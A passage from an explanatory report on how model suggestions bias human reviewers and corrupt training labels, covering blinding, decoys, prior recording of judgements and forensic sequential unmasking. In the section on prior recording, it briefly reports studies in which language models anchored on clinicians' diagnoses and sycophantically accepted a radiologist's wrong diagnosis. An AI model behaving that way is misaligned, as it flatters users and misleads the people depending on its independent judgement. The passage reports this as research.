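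Suppose reviewers who look at a fault choose it 95% of the time when it is right, whatever its position. When it is wrong, those who look at it choose it 30% of the time in position 1 but only 5% of the time in position 3. As before, reviewers look at position 1 in 90% of cases and position 3 in 30%.

| | Fault in position 1 | Fault in position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports for which it is right | 10% | 20% |
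| Observed choice rate | 32.9% | 6.9% |
| After inverse propensity weighting | 36.5% | 23% |
| After correcting for trust bias too | 10% | 20% |

Weighting alone still puts the worse fault first. *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that no propensity weighting can remove trust bias. People sometimes choose a fault that is never right because it is at the top of the list, and multiplying those choices by a positive weight can't bring its score to zero.

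The observed choice rate equals α × (share of reports for which the fault is right) + β. β is the rate at which reviewers would choose a fault that was always wrong, and α is how much higher the rate would be for one that was always right. To correct for this, the paper subtracts β from the observed rate and then divides by α. For position 1, β = 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27 and α = 0.9 × (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.585. The observed rate is 0.3285, so the corrected share is (0.3285 − 0.27) / 0.585 = 0.10, as in the table.

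*Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) shows that the correction remains biased when the estimates of α and β are inaccurate. If the company put β at 0.24 instead of 0.27, the corrected share would rise from 10% to 15%. Swaps alone can't separate trust from looking, so Agarwal and colleagues estimate the two with a statistical model of the click log. A more direct option for the company is to take reports whose cause engineers have established, put a wrong fault at the top for some of them, and count how often reviewers choose it.

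In search logs from Gmail and Google Drive, Agarwal and colleagues found that people who looked at a result clicked it about equally often in every position if it was relevant, but much more often near the top if it was irrelevant. In a live test on Gmail, with about 100 million searches per version, their correction raised the click rate by a small but statistically significant 0.33% compared with ordinary weighting. The correction only multiplies clicks by a weight, so it can't remove trust bias completely. People searching their own email tend to know what they are looking for, so rank may matter more to a reviewer who is unsure which fault is right.

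### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Rank can influence experts too. Dror and Wertheim (2011) found this effect among fingerprint examiners in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. Police use a search program to compare a crime-scene mark with a database of known prints. The program returns a ranked list of candidates, and an examiner decides whether any of them matches.

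The researchers added prepared candidate lists to the ordinary work of 23 qualified examiners, who didn't know they were in a study. Each examiner received 160 marks of medium or low quality, with 10 or 20 candidates per mark. Together, the examiners made 55,200 comparisons. Most lists contained no match. In the others, the researchers put the true match at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the bottom.

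Examiners missed 27% of the true matches, either by rejecting them or by calling them inconclusive. The true match's position had no significant overall effect, with error rates of 26% at the top, 28% near the top, 31% near the bottom and 26% at the bottom. But when examiners worked quickly, they were more likely to miss a match that wasn't in first place. They also spent longer on the true match when it was at the top.

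Examiners made only 49 false identifications in the whole experiment, and these clustered in the first two positions. In 37 of them, the examiner marked more than one match on the same list, which suggests a slip with the mouse. The remaining 12 were also concentrated near the top. On the 20-candidate lists that contained the true match, all four false identifications were in the first two positions, and the true match was further down.

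Dror and Wertheim argue that similarity alone can't explain this, since the examiners passed over a true match. But the wrong candidates near the top probably also looked most like the mark, so the resemblance may have misled some examiners. In a second experiment, the researchers shuffled some lists so that rank no longer reflected similarity. The 31 false identifications again clustered near the top, but the researchers didn't test the shuffled lists separately. Changing the spread of the similarity scores had no overall effect on missed matches in either of two experiments.

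Examiners had to compare every candidate on the list, so inverse propensity weighting would have given every position the same weight and corrected nothing. If a search program retrained on their decisions, even a few false identifications near the top of the list would reinforce the program's ranking errors. The company could limit this by hiding ranks and scores from its reviewers, a step the next section covers.

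### When a list makes the joint choice worse

Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023), in *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, examine mathematically what happens when people rely on the order of a list. An algorithm ranks *n* items and shows its top *k* to a person, who picks one. The goal is to pick the best item. The algorithm's and the person's rankings both contain random errors that follow the *Mallows model*, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of items it puts in the wrong order.

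Under full anchoring, the person takes the algorithm's ranking as the truth and makes random errors around it. Donahue and colleagues prove that the item the person picks from the algorithm's list is then always less likely to be the best one than the algorithm's own first choice. This holds however accurate the person and the algorithm are, for any list that has at least two items and omits at least one.

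For example, suppose the algorithm's first item is best 60% of the time and its second 25% of the time. Suppose also that a fully anchored person picks the first item 80% of the time and the second 20%, regardless of which is better. Together they choose the best item 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 53% of the time, compared with 60% for the algorithm alone, because the person adds no information and sometimes picks an item that is less likely to be best.

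The proof doesn't show that people should stop reviewing suggestions. Real reviewers use at least some of their own knowledge. The person in the model also has to choose from the list, but a reviewer with a "none of these" button can reject the whole list. And the proof compares this person only with the algorithm alone, so an anchored person might still do better with the list than without it.

Without anchoring, the results are more encouraging. If the person and the algorithm are equally accurate and the algorithm shows exactly two items, the pair finds the best item more often than either would alone. When their accuracy differs, the pair can still outperform the more accurate of the two, but mostly when that is the person. When the algorithm shows two of three items and is more accurate than the person, the pair outperforms it only if its advantage is very small.

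Partial anchoring gives results in between. In simulations with five items and equally accurate partners, the pair did better than either partner alone when anchoring was weak or the list was short. A short list limits the damage from anchoring, but it leaves the company less room to show candidates that reviewers have never judged. The company could show two faults and occasionally replace the second with a random one, though collecting evidence on all 44 faults would then take longer.

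## Hiding suggestions from reviewers

Random display and weighting correct for which candidates reviewers see, but they don't stop a visible suggestion from changing a reviewer's judgement. To reduce that effect, the company can hide the suggestion, or some of what the tool shows alongside it. This is called *blinding*, and it comes in degrees:

| What the tool hides | Influence it removes | Influence it leaves |
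|---|---|---|
| The suggestion itself | Anchoring on the answer, and the temptation to accept it to save effort | Habits that reviewers picked up from earlier suggestions |
| The fact that anyone suggested the item | The assumption that somebody thinks the item is right | The pull of the item's own content |
| Who or what suggested it | Trust or distrust of the model | The knowledge that somebody proposed it |
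| The model's score | Deference to a high number | The pull of the suggestion and its rank |
| Its rank | The belief that the top item is the best | The habit of looking at the top first, which shuffling spreads evenly over the items |
| Other reviewers' decisions | Conformity with colleagues | The influence of a suggestion that they all saw |

Reviewers can choose between "defect" and "user error" without seeing the system's suggestion, so the company can hide it completely. But they have to read a proposed code edit to judge it, so the company can hide only facts about the edit, such as its source and score.

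### Face-matching experiments

Face matching is convenient for measuring these influences because researchers know the right answers. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. The others also saw a verdict on each pair, supposedly from a computer or from another person. For any given pair, half of this second group saw the verdict "same person" and half saw "different people".

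| Verdict shown | Answered "same" when the people were different | Answered "same" when the person was the same |
|---|---|---|
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

Average accuracy was similar across conditions, at 73% to 75%. More volunteers distrusted other people at this task than distrusted computers (18% against 8%), but volunteers changed their answers by the same amount in response to verdicts from either source. Hiding the source would therefore have had little effect. In Schroeder and colleagues' tagging experiment, disclosing AI as the source also had only a small effect.

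Howard and colleagues also measured volunteers' ability to distinguish faces separately from their *criterion*, the amount of resemblance they required before answering "same person". The verdicts shifted the criterion but had no clear effect on ability. Telling reviewers to look more carefully may not help much if a suggestion changes how much evidence they require.

The audit formula gives an adoption probability of 0.06 to 0.08 here, far below the 0.32 to 0.78 in the labelling studies described earlier. Volunteers had to rate every pair on a seven-point scale, so following the verdict saved them no work. The verdicts were also wrong half the time, which some volunteers may have noticed. Verdicts have more influence when conditions are harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found this effect when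 the faces wore masks, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports it for people in a hurry.

In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 people a picture of a criminal and three candidates, all presumably innocent, from a supposed database search. In one task, the candidates' faces carried confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84, which were unrelated to actual resemblance. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the criminal, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But they were about equally likely to pick each of the three as the criminal. The highest score always appeared first, so rank could partly explain the difference in ratings.

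In the other task, each face came with a random piece of biography. Of the participants who identified someone, 51% chose the man with a record of similar crimes, and 23% chose the man who had served in the military. Hiding the model's score would not stop such details from influencing reviewers. The study probably provides little evidence about the exact size of either effect, since only 14% of participants passed its attention check and none were professional examiners.

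Hiding the score but not the verdict can backfire. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024), people were equally accurate whether they saw a system's similarity score or only its verdict, but with only the verdict they leaned towards answering "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. A bare verdict doesn't show reviewers that a case is close, as a borderline score does. If the company can't hide the verdict, it should test whether hiding the score helps.

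### Asking "what is this?" instead of "is this X?"

The wording of a question can suggest an answer. "Is this user error?" names one cause, and a reviewer can say yes without considering any other, whereas "What caused this incident?" requires the reviewer to compare possible causes. Suppose a customer overtightened a cap whose seal had already cracked. A reviewer could reasonably answer yes to both "Is this user error?" and "Is this a defect?", so the stored label would depend on which question the tool displayed.

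This happened on a large scale with ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. Its makers searched the web for each class name, then showed annotators grids of the results and asked which images contained that class. If a convincing majority said yes, the image entered the collection under the search term. Annotators never chose between classes and didn't know what the other classes were.

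Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues repeated this procedure on 10,000 of the images in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), but also asked annotators about labels that ten image classifiers had proposed. For nearly 40% of the images, annotators accepted another label at least as often as the official one, and for more than 70%, at least half as often. Some of these answers were right, because over a fifth of the images contain objects from two or more classes. But annotators often accepted as many as ten classes for an image in which they saw only one object. In such cases, the official label came from the search engine, and the annotators had done little to check it.

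The researchers then gave new annotators a short list of labels for each image and asked them to pick the main object. Far fewer labels got votes from at least two annotators. Part of that drop follows from the method, since nine people who each pick one main object can give two votes to at most four labels. Still, the annotators had to choose between labels that they could previously have accepted together. Their choice matched the official label for only about 80% of images.

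A list of 1,000 classes is too long to show annotators, so even this version relied on models to propose the options. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) also had annotators judge several labels together. Six models proposed an average of 7.4 labels per image, but these lists still missed about 3% of the correct labels.

### Reviewing a random share of reports without suggestions

The audit described earlier withheld the suggestion on about 5% of reports to measure its influence. Correcting the model takes many more unaided labels, over 37.5% of the total in the running example. The company could collect them as follows:

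1. Select reports at random as they arrive, before anyone sees the model's output.
2. Remove every trace of the suggestion. A prefilled answer is easy to spot, but a queue called "likely user error" or a list sorted by score gives the suggestion away just as well.
3. Ask what caused the incident, with "defect", "user error" and "can't tell" in random order.
4. Send the reports to reviewers who have never used the assisted tool, if the company has set such a group aside.
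5. Hide colleagues' decisions on the same report.
6. Run the model on the report anyway, and store its answer together with a note that the reviewer didn't see it.

The last step lets the company compare the model's answers with those of people who didn't see them. But if reviewers receive only reports that the model classified as "user error", they can work out the suggestion without seeing it. The company therefore also needs to send some reports that the model classified as "defect" through the same queue.

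### Mixing the system's candidates with others

Suppose the system also writes a one-sentence explanation for each defect, such as "the valve stuck because cleaning fluid left a residue", and engineers approve or reject it. They have to read the explanation, but they don't need to know where it came from. The company can mix it with explanations from other sources:

1. Collect explanations of the same reports from the current model, an older model and people.
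2. Add *decoys*, which the company knows to be wrong, and some explanations it knows to be right. A decoy could be a cause that laboratory tests have ruled out, or a correct explanation with one decisive detail changed.
3. Rewrite everything in the same format and at about the same length, then check that the meaning hasn't changed.
4. Show the explanations in random order, without sources, scores or earlier decisions. Tell reviewers that some are wrong, but not how many.
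5. Store the sources separately and match them to the decisions afterwards.
6. Keep the decoys out of the repair records, and tell reviewers which ones they were when the batch is finished.

Stewart and Kukucka recommend a similar method for police face searches. The list of candidates would include people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who died before it happened. If an examiner picks one of them, the mistake is obvious, whereas a wrong choice from an ordinary list of suspects may go unnoticed.

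A plausible explanation can still persuade a reviewer who doesn't know its source. Decoys show how often this happens. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of the explanations known to be right, 30% of the decoys and 60% of the system's explanations. If *s* is the share of the system's explanations that are right, then

0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.6,

so s = 0.5. The approval rate of 60% overstates the system's accuracy by 10 percentage points. With 100 decoys, the 30% has a margin of about 9 points either way, which puts *s* anywhere between 0.41 and 0.57 even if the other two figures are exact. The calculation also assumes that decoys are as tempting as the system's real mistakes. Obvious decoys would make reviewers look more discerning than they are.

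Test items take up time that reviewers could have spent on new ones. If decoys and known-right explanations each make up 10% of the batch, a fifth of the work produces no new labels. Tsipras and colleagues included at least five images known to belong to the class in every grid of 48. They discarded 3,617 of 35,406 completed grids, about 10%, because annotators had missed too many of these images. Known-right items catch people who skip through the work, but someone who approves everything would pass, so decoys are also needed.

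### Checking that reviewers can't tell the source

Reviewers who have read thousands of the system's explanations may recognise its style, such as an opening it often uses or an unusually tidy sentence. The company can check by asking them to guess the source of a sample of explanations, with "don't know" as an option. It should ask only after they have finished the batch, because asking earlier would make them think about the source while judging.

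Suppose reviewers guess "system" for 70 of 100 explanations from the system and for 40 of 100 from people. The difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of about 13 either way, so they can partly tell the sources apart. If they couldn't, the difference would be near zero. The overall share of correct guesses can mislead when one source supplies more of the explanations. If 90% come from the system, a reviewer who always guesses "system" is right 90% of the time, even if they can't tell the sources apart.

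Reviewers can guess the source correctly even when the format doesn't reveal it. They might guess "system" whenever an explanation is good, and be right because the system writes better ones. The company can ask reviewers for their reasons, and compare their guesses on explanations it knows to be correct. If reviewers still recognise the system's explanations, the formatting needs more work. The company should also check whether recognition affects approval, by comparing approval rates for known-correct explanations that reviewers attributed to the system with rates for those they attributed to people.

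As a related check, Stewart and Kukucka asked participants what they thought the study was about and excluded the seven of 156 who guessed correctly. An open question like this probably misses people with only a vague suspicion, so asking participants to guess about each item directly is a stricter test.

### Sequential unmasking in forensic science

Forensic scientists have the most developed procedures for deciding what an examiner should see and when. One reason is the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whom FBI examiners wrongly linked to the Madrid train bombing with "100%" certainty. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022), in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*, describe what went wrong. A database search had ranked his fingerprint as similar to one from the scene. Examiners compared the two side by side without first studying each alone,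 and they knew that he was on a watch list. The examiners who verified the match knew the first examiner's conclusion.

Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is meant to prevent this kind of circular reasoning. *Context Management Toolbox* (Dror, Thompson and colleagues, 2015) describes a procedure in which an examiner first analyses the mark from the crime scene and documents what it shows, and only then sees the suspect's print. An earlier version let examiners make any later change to the first analysis as long as they documented it. LSU restricts changes, for instance by limiting their number, because documentation makes bias easier to see but doesn't remove it.

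The expanded version, LSU-E, applies to any expert decision. Dror and Kukucka (2021), in *Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)*, start from the finding that the same information can lead to different decisions when people receive it in a different order. Examiners begin with the evidence itself. For everything else, the laboratory considers three properties:

- **Biasing power:** how strongly the information pushes towards one conclusion.
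- **Objectivity:** how little its meaning depends on who interprets it.
- **Relevance:** how essential it is to the task.

Reviewers see the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first, and irrelevant information stays hidden from them. Quigley-McBride and colleagues rate common kinds of information from 1 to 5. Another examiner's decision scores 4 for biasing power and 5 for irrelevance, so a second examiner shouldn't see it. Fingerprint search rankings also score 4 for biasing power but only 3 for irrelevance, so hiding them is harder to justify. Comparing a mark with a single suspect's print scores 4 for biasing power, while using a line-up that includes other people's prints scores 2.

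Somebody has to do the sorting. CSAFE's *How Much Information is Too Much?* (2019) describes laboratories in which a case manager knows the whole case and gives each examiner only what a particular test requires. In the incident tool, software could do most of this. A reviewer might first see photographs of the broken part, then the customer's account, which may already blame the product, and finally the product's fault history. The model's suggestion would come last or not at all. (Storing an answer before revealing it is the subject of the next section.)

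Delaying information doesn't always prevent bias. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, had 308 people, most of whom had no experience of such work, judge how likely a fictitious offender was to reoffend. Participants completed a standard risk scale, learned the correct score and decided how closely to follow it. Irrelevant details about the case made them follow the score less closely, even when they received those details only after completing the scale.

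Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that LSU-E would have excluded the irrelevant details instead of delaying them, and that assessors don't normally learn the correct score. In their reply, *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025), Oberlader and Verschuere answer that psychologists who assess offenders often have little guidance on which details are relevant. Both sides have a point, but the experiment still shows a risk of training on final decisions, because participants in both groups had seen the irrelevant details before they made theirs.

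Order also had little effect in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, which studied deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants who had reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the circumstances they learned about later. An autopsy alone provides little evidence of whether such a death was suicide or homicide, so the circumstances outweighed it in either order. Showing reviewers the evidence first therefore doesn't make up for weak evidence. If a report contains only one vague sentence, a reviewer may follow the suggestion however late it appears.

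### Whether blinding withholds useful information

Hiding information that is essential to a decision can do harm. Freeman and Strömmer (2021), in *Letter to the Editor re: Dror and Kukucka*, give the example of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch the widely seen video before the autopsy. Freeman and Strömmer argue that investigators need to start from the circumstances of a sudden death in custody and should never ignore them. Undark's *When does context become bias?* (2025) raises the related problem of who decides what is relevant.

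The same distinction applies to the incident tool. A model that uses only the report can give the reviewer a verdict, but no new facts. If the model also uses sales data, that data might show that 300 customers reported the same fault this month. The company can then show the reviewer the 300 reports and still hide the verdict. The number may also influence the reviewer, but the reviewer can weigh and question it as evidence.

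The company can also use the suggestion without showing it to the reviewer. Howard and colleagues mention an arrangement in which the examiner and the algorithm decide independently and a third party combines the results. Suppose the model is right on 90% of reports, unaided reviewers are right on 80%, and their errors are independent. The odds that the model is right are 9 to 1, and they rise to 36 to 1, a probability of about 97%, if a reviewer who hasn't seen its suggestion agrees with it.

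If the reviewer sees the suggestion and *a* is 0.6, agreement is much weaker evidence that the suggestion is right. The reviewer accepts 92% of right suggestions but also 68% of wrong ones, so agreement raises the chance that the model is right from 90% to only 92%. Blinded reviewers disagree with 80% of wrong suggestions, compared with 32% for reviewers who see them. But blinded reviewers also disagree with more right suggestions, and someone has to settle disagreements on 26 of every 100 reports instead of about 10.

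Hiding suggestions works only if unaided reviewers are reasonably accurate. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users* notes that modern face-recognition systems are often much better than the average person, and *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports experiments in which their help made people more accurate. Tsipras and colleagues point out that non-experts can't be expected to distinguish ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier. The company can give unaided novices definitions and worked examples that don't come from the model, or send the novices' share of the reports to experts. But if most reviewers would choose the wrong answer on their own, hiding the suggestion won't correct the model, and the company needs labels from engineers who have examined the product.

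## Recording judgement and confidence before the suggestion appears

In *prior recording*, the tool stores the reviewer's own answer and confidence, then reveals the suggestion and lets the reviewer reconsider. This yields an independent label, as never showing the suggestion would, but still gives the reviewer the model's help. Psychologists who study advice call this sequence the judge-advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a prediction and rated their confidence, read an AI's prediction and explanation, then gave a final prediction and a new confidence rating.

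### The procedure

For the incident reports, the steps are:

1. Run the model and store its suggestion where the reviewer can't see it.
2. Show the report and ask what caused the incident, with no answer selected in advance.
3. Ask how likely that answer is to be right, as a percentage.
4. Lock the answer and the confidence.
5. Reveal the suggestion.
6. Ask for a final answer and confidence, even if nothing has changed.
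7. If either has changed, ask for a short reason.

The model has to produce its suggestion first because language models can anchor on people's answers. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, told a version of GPT-4 to analyse each medical case independently before considering the clinician's diagnoses. In a sample of cases where the model had received those diagnoses, its own list included all three of them 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it hadn't received them. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five language models 200 diagnostic cases. The models were right on 54% to 65% of them, but on only 29% to 44% when the prompt added that a radiologist favoured a particular wrong diagnosis. If the incident model could read the reviewer's first answer, its suggestion might repeat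 it.

The tool should keep these fields for every report:

| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Report, reviewer and model version | Allows comparisons within one reviewer or one version |
| First answer and confidence | Supplies the training label |
| Main evidence for the first answer | Helps a later checker see what the reviewer noticed |
| Suggestion and score, exactly as displayed | Shows what could have influenced the reviewer |
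| Final answer and confidence | Supplies the decision on this report |
| Reason for any change | Separates a newly noticed fact from deference |
| Sequence number and time of each event | Proves the order |
| Number of suggestions the reviewer has seen before | Helps detect carry-over from earlier work |

### Checking the order

The server should send the suggestion only after it has stored the first answer. If the suggestion is already in the web page and merely invisible, a curious reviewer can find it. A program can then accept the first answer as a training label only if:

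- the log contains one first answer, with a confidence in the allowed range
- the lock comes before any event that displayed the suggestion
- the first answer hasn't changed since the lock
- the displayed suggestion matches the one stored at the start.

If a record fails, the company can still act on the final answer, but it shouldn't treat the first as unaided.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a similar protocol for accountants who use a language model on questions such as whether a client can stay in business. The model's panel stays hidden until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The accountant then reads the model's answer with its sources, writes down any disagreement, and signs a final conclusion.

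Huang and colleagues wrote a program that checks the order of events, and it gave the correct result on 26 test logs, 21 of them deliberately corrupted. They warn that two events can have the same timestamp, so a live system needs sequence numbers.

Such a program can't detect whether the accountant thought about the estimate or typed an arbitrary number to see the model's answer. The company could look for first answers entered within a second or two, or for reviewers who always enter the same confidence. It could also withhold the suggestion after the first answer on a few random reports, so that reviewers can't count on being able to change their answer.

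### What confidence adds

Suppose a reviewer first answers "defect" with 70% confidence. The tool then reveals its suggestion, "user error, 90%", and the reviewer lowers their confidence in "defect" to 35%.

We can measure the suggestion's influence by converting each probability *p* to *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)). Log-odds are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) defines the weight of a piece of evidence as the change it makes to the log-odds.

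| | Probability of "defect" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's first answer | 70% | +0.85 |
| Model's suggestion | 10% | −2.20 |
| Reviewer's final answer | 35% | −0.62 |

The reviewer moved by −0.62 − 0.85 = −1.47. Treating the suggestion as independent evidence and taking it at face value would have meant moving by −2.20, down to a probability of 21%. The reviewer therefore gave the suggestion a weight of 1.47 / 2.20, or about two thirds. Less than full weight is sensible here, because the reviewer and the model read the same report and their evidence overlaps. (The scale should stop at 1% and 99%, since the log-odds of 0% and 100% are infinite.)

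Without confidence ratings, the log would miss some of the suggestion's influence. A reviewer whose confidence moves from 70% to 55% still says "defect", so the answer alone shows no change. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that if the first answer already matches the advice, the final answer can't show whether the person relied on it. A change in confidence can show this reliance. A reviewer who says "user error" at 60% and rises to 85% after seeing a matching suggestion has given it a weight of about 0.6.

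Confidence also indicates which first answers reviewers are most likely to change. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analyses 206 trials in which 27 participants initially disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer, whether or not the AI was right. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the reviewer's own view is missing from the final answer mostly on hard cases, where the model may also need correcting.

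If the company trains on the final answer, it feeds the model's own prediction back into it. If the tool stores only the class, a final estimate of a 35% chance of a defect becomes a "user error" label, even though the person thought a defect more likely before seeing the suggestion.

Storing the reviewer's percentage helps, but the suggestion still influences a percentage given after it appears. Suppose every reviewer would say 70% alone, but after seeing the suggestion adds two thirds of its log-odds to their own, and each retrained model reproduces the reviewers' average final answer. The model's probability of "defect" rises from 10% to 35%, 61% and 76%, and eventually settles at 93%. The model predicts the right class but with far too much confidence, because each round adds the reviewers' judgement to a suggestion that already contains it. Training on the reviewers' first answers would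 bring the model to 70% in one round and keep it there.

### Checking confidence against outcomes

A reviewer's stated confidence of 70% is useful only if about 70% of the judgements given that confidence are right. To check this, the company needs reports for which engineers have established the cause by examining the product. It should pick these reports at random, because engineers otherwise tend to see the disputed ones. The final answers can't serve as the standard because the model has influenced them.

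The company then groups first answers by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were right. If a reviewer was right on 70 of the 100 reports they marked as 90% confident, with a margin of error of about 9 reports either way, that reviewer is overconfident. The company can treat this reviewer's 90% as 70%, which lowers the log-odds from 2.20 to 0.85.

A single figure for the quality of such estimates is the *Brier score*. In the version used by Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, it equals

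1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 1. Someone who is right 70% of the time averages 0.79 by stating 70%, but only 0.75 by stating 90%. Honest estimates earn the most on average, and Green and Chen therefore based their participants' bonuses on the score.

The company shouldn't replace this check with a general question about confidence. After the task, Green and Chen asked participants how confident they had been in their decisions. More confident participants didn't perform better in any condition, and they performed worse in two. Each participant gave only one rating for the whole task, so confidence in individual answers could still be informative.

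### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how recording a judgement first affects professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company, each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. A model gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those at 60% or above. Eleven radiologists saw this output together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the output and could revise. The answer key came from 10 to 13 experts who had labelled each image independently.

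| | Output shown at once | Output shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that radiologists reported | 71% | 65% |
| Jump in reporting at the flag threshold | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 90% |
| Average time per image | about 190 seconds | about 190 seconds |
| Images on which they found the model useful | 36% | 17% |

The second row isolates the effect of the flag. The model's scores for a finding at 61% and one at 59% are almost the same, but only the first carries a flag. Among radiologists who saw the output at once, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by 24 percentage points at the threshold. It jumped by 11 points in the other group, even though those radiologists hardly ever changed their answers after seeing the flags. Much of this smaller jump probably reflects differences between the findings themselves, which would put the flag's effect in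 the first group closer to 13 points.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 judgements, or 5% of those in which they had disagreed with the model. In 47 of the 70, they added a finding that the model had flagged. The group had roughly 1,160 flagged findings to consider, so it must have reported about 61% of them before seeing any flags. Measured against that baseline, showing the flags from the start led radiologists to report about a quarter of the flagged findings they would otherwise have left out, compared with about a tenth when the flags appeared afterwards. The comparison is rough because different people worked in each group.

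Accuracy barely differed between the two groups because following the model more closely helped in some cases and hurt in others. On the findings with the most reliable answer key, radiologists who saw the output at once were 96% accurate when the model was right, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the model was wrong, the figures were 62% and 66%. The model alone was 94% accurate across all findings, so the group that answered first ignored many correct suggestions.

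The flags mainly influenced the reporting of minor findings. Of the flagged findings that needed immediate care, radiologists reported 67% when they saw the flags from the start and 65% when they answered before seeing them. They may have examined these findings more carefully in both cases.

With only eleven and eight radiologists, the study can't detect small differences. The gap between 71% and 65% was significant only by the looser standard the researchers had chosen. Participants also had one image per animal and no medical history, so they had less information than they would at work.

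The likelihood sliders on Fogliato and colleagues' form started at 0%, and about three quarters of the answers stayed there. The researchers couldn't tell whether a radiologist was sure that a finding was absent or had just left the slider alone. The incident tool should therefore leave its confidence field blank until the reviewer fills it in.

### Two experiments with crowdworkers

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 crowdworkers to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think: they answered first and then updated, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or clicked a button to see it.

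When the AI had picked the wrong ingredient, people with the three designs followed it 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw suggestions immediately. They were also right more often (27% against 8%). But people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the suggestions still had a lot of influence on final answers under the three designs. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the designs didn't improve accuracy.

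The experiment found no significant differences between the three designs, and the figures above pool them, so it can't show that answering first works better than waiting. Participants rated the systems with these designs as more complex, and they tended to like and trust a system less when it helped them do well on cases the AI got wrong. If a company introduces prior recording, the reviewers who benefit most from it are likely to complain.

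Green and Chen had 1,156 crowdworkers estimate the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be rearrested before trial, and 732 estimate the risk that a borrower would default. Each judged 40 real cases with known outcomes. These are the average Brier scores:

| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Algorithm's estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
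| Answer first: first estimate | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Answer first: final estimate | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Answering first gave the best results of any condition that involved people, though the advantage over showing the algorithm's estimate immediately was small. It also reduced a racial disparity. When the algorithm rated a defendant as riskier than people did, it raised participants' estimates more for black defendants than for white ones, and this gap was about four fifths smaller when participants answered first.

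The third row matters most for retraining. Participants made their first estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer for that case, yet these estimates were more accurate than those of people who never saw the algorithm, apparently because participants had learned from its answers to earlier cases. This helped because the algorithm was more accurate than they were. But Glickman and Sharot's participants learned a biased classifier's errors in the same way, so even if the company records people's judgements before showing suggestions, it still needs some labels from people who have never used the system.

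### A trial with physicians

Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 American physicians to consult the team's version of GPT-4 either from the start of a case or after answering on their own. The physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, and graders who didn't know which group each physician was in scored their reasoning, diagnoses and next steps.

Physicians who used the model from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw its output and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. However, physicians who used the model from the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, a statistically significant difference.

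Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians often revised their responses. After they saw the model's output, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Besides giving its own answer, the model in most cases listed where it agreed and disagreed with the physician and commented on both positions, and the physician then had to keep or revise each response. The radiologists had to reopen a 33-finding form they had just completed. The design of the second step may therefore matter as much as the order of the steps.

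The model had been given the physicians' first answers, so part of the gap between the two groups may come from the model anchoring on them. A tool that stored its suggestion before receiving those answers might do better.

### Protecting the label without losing good advice

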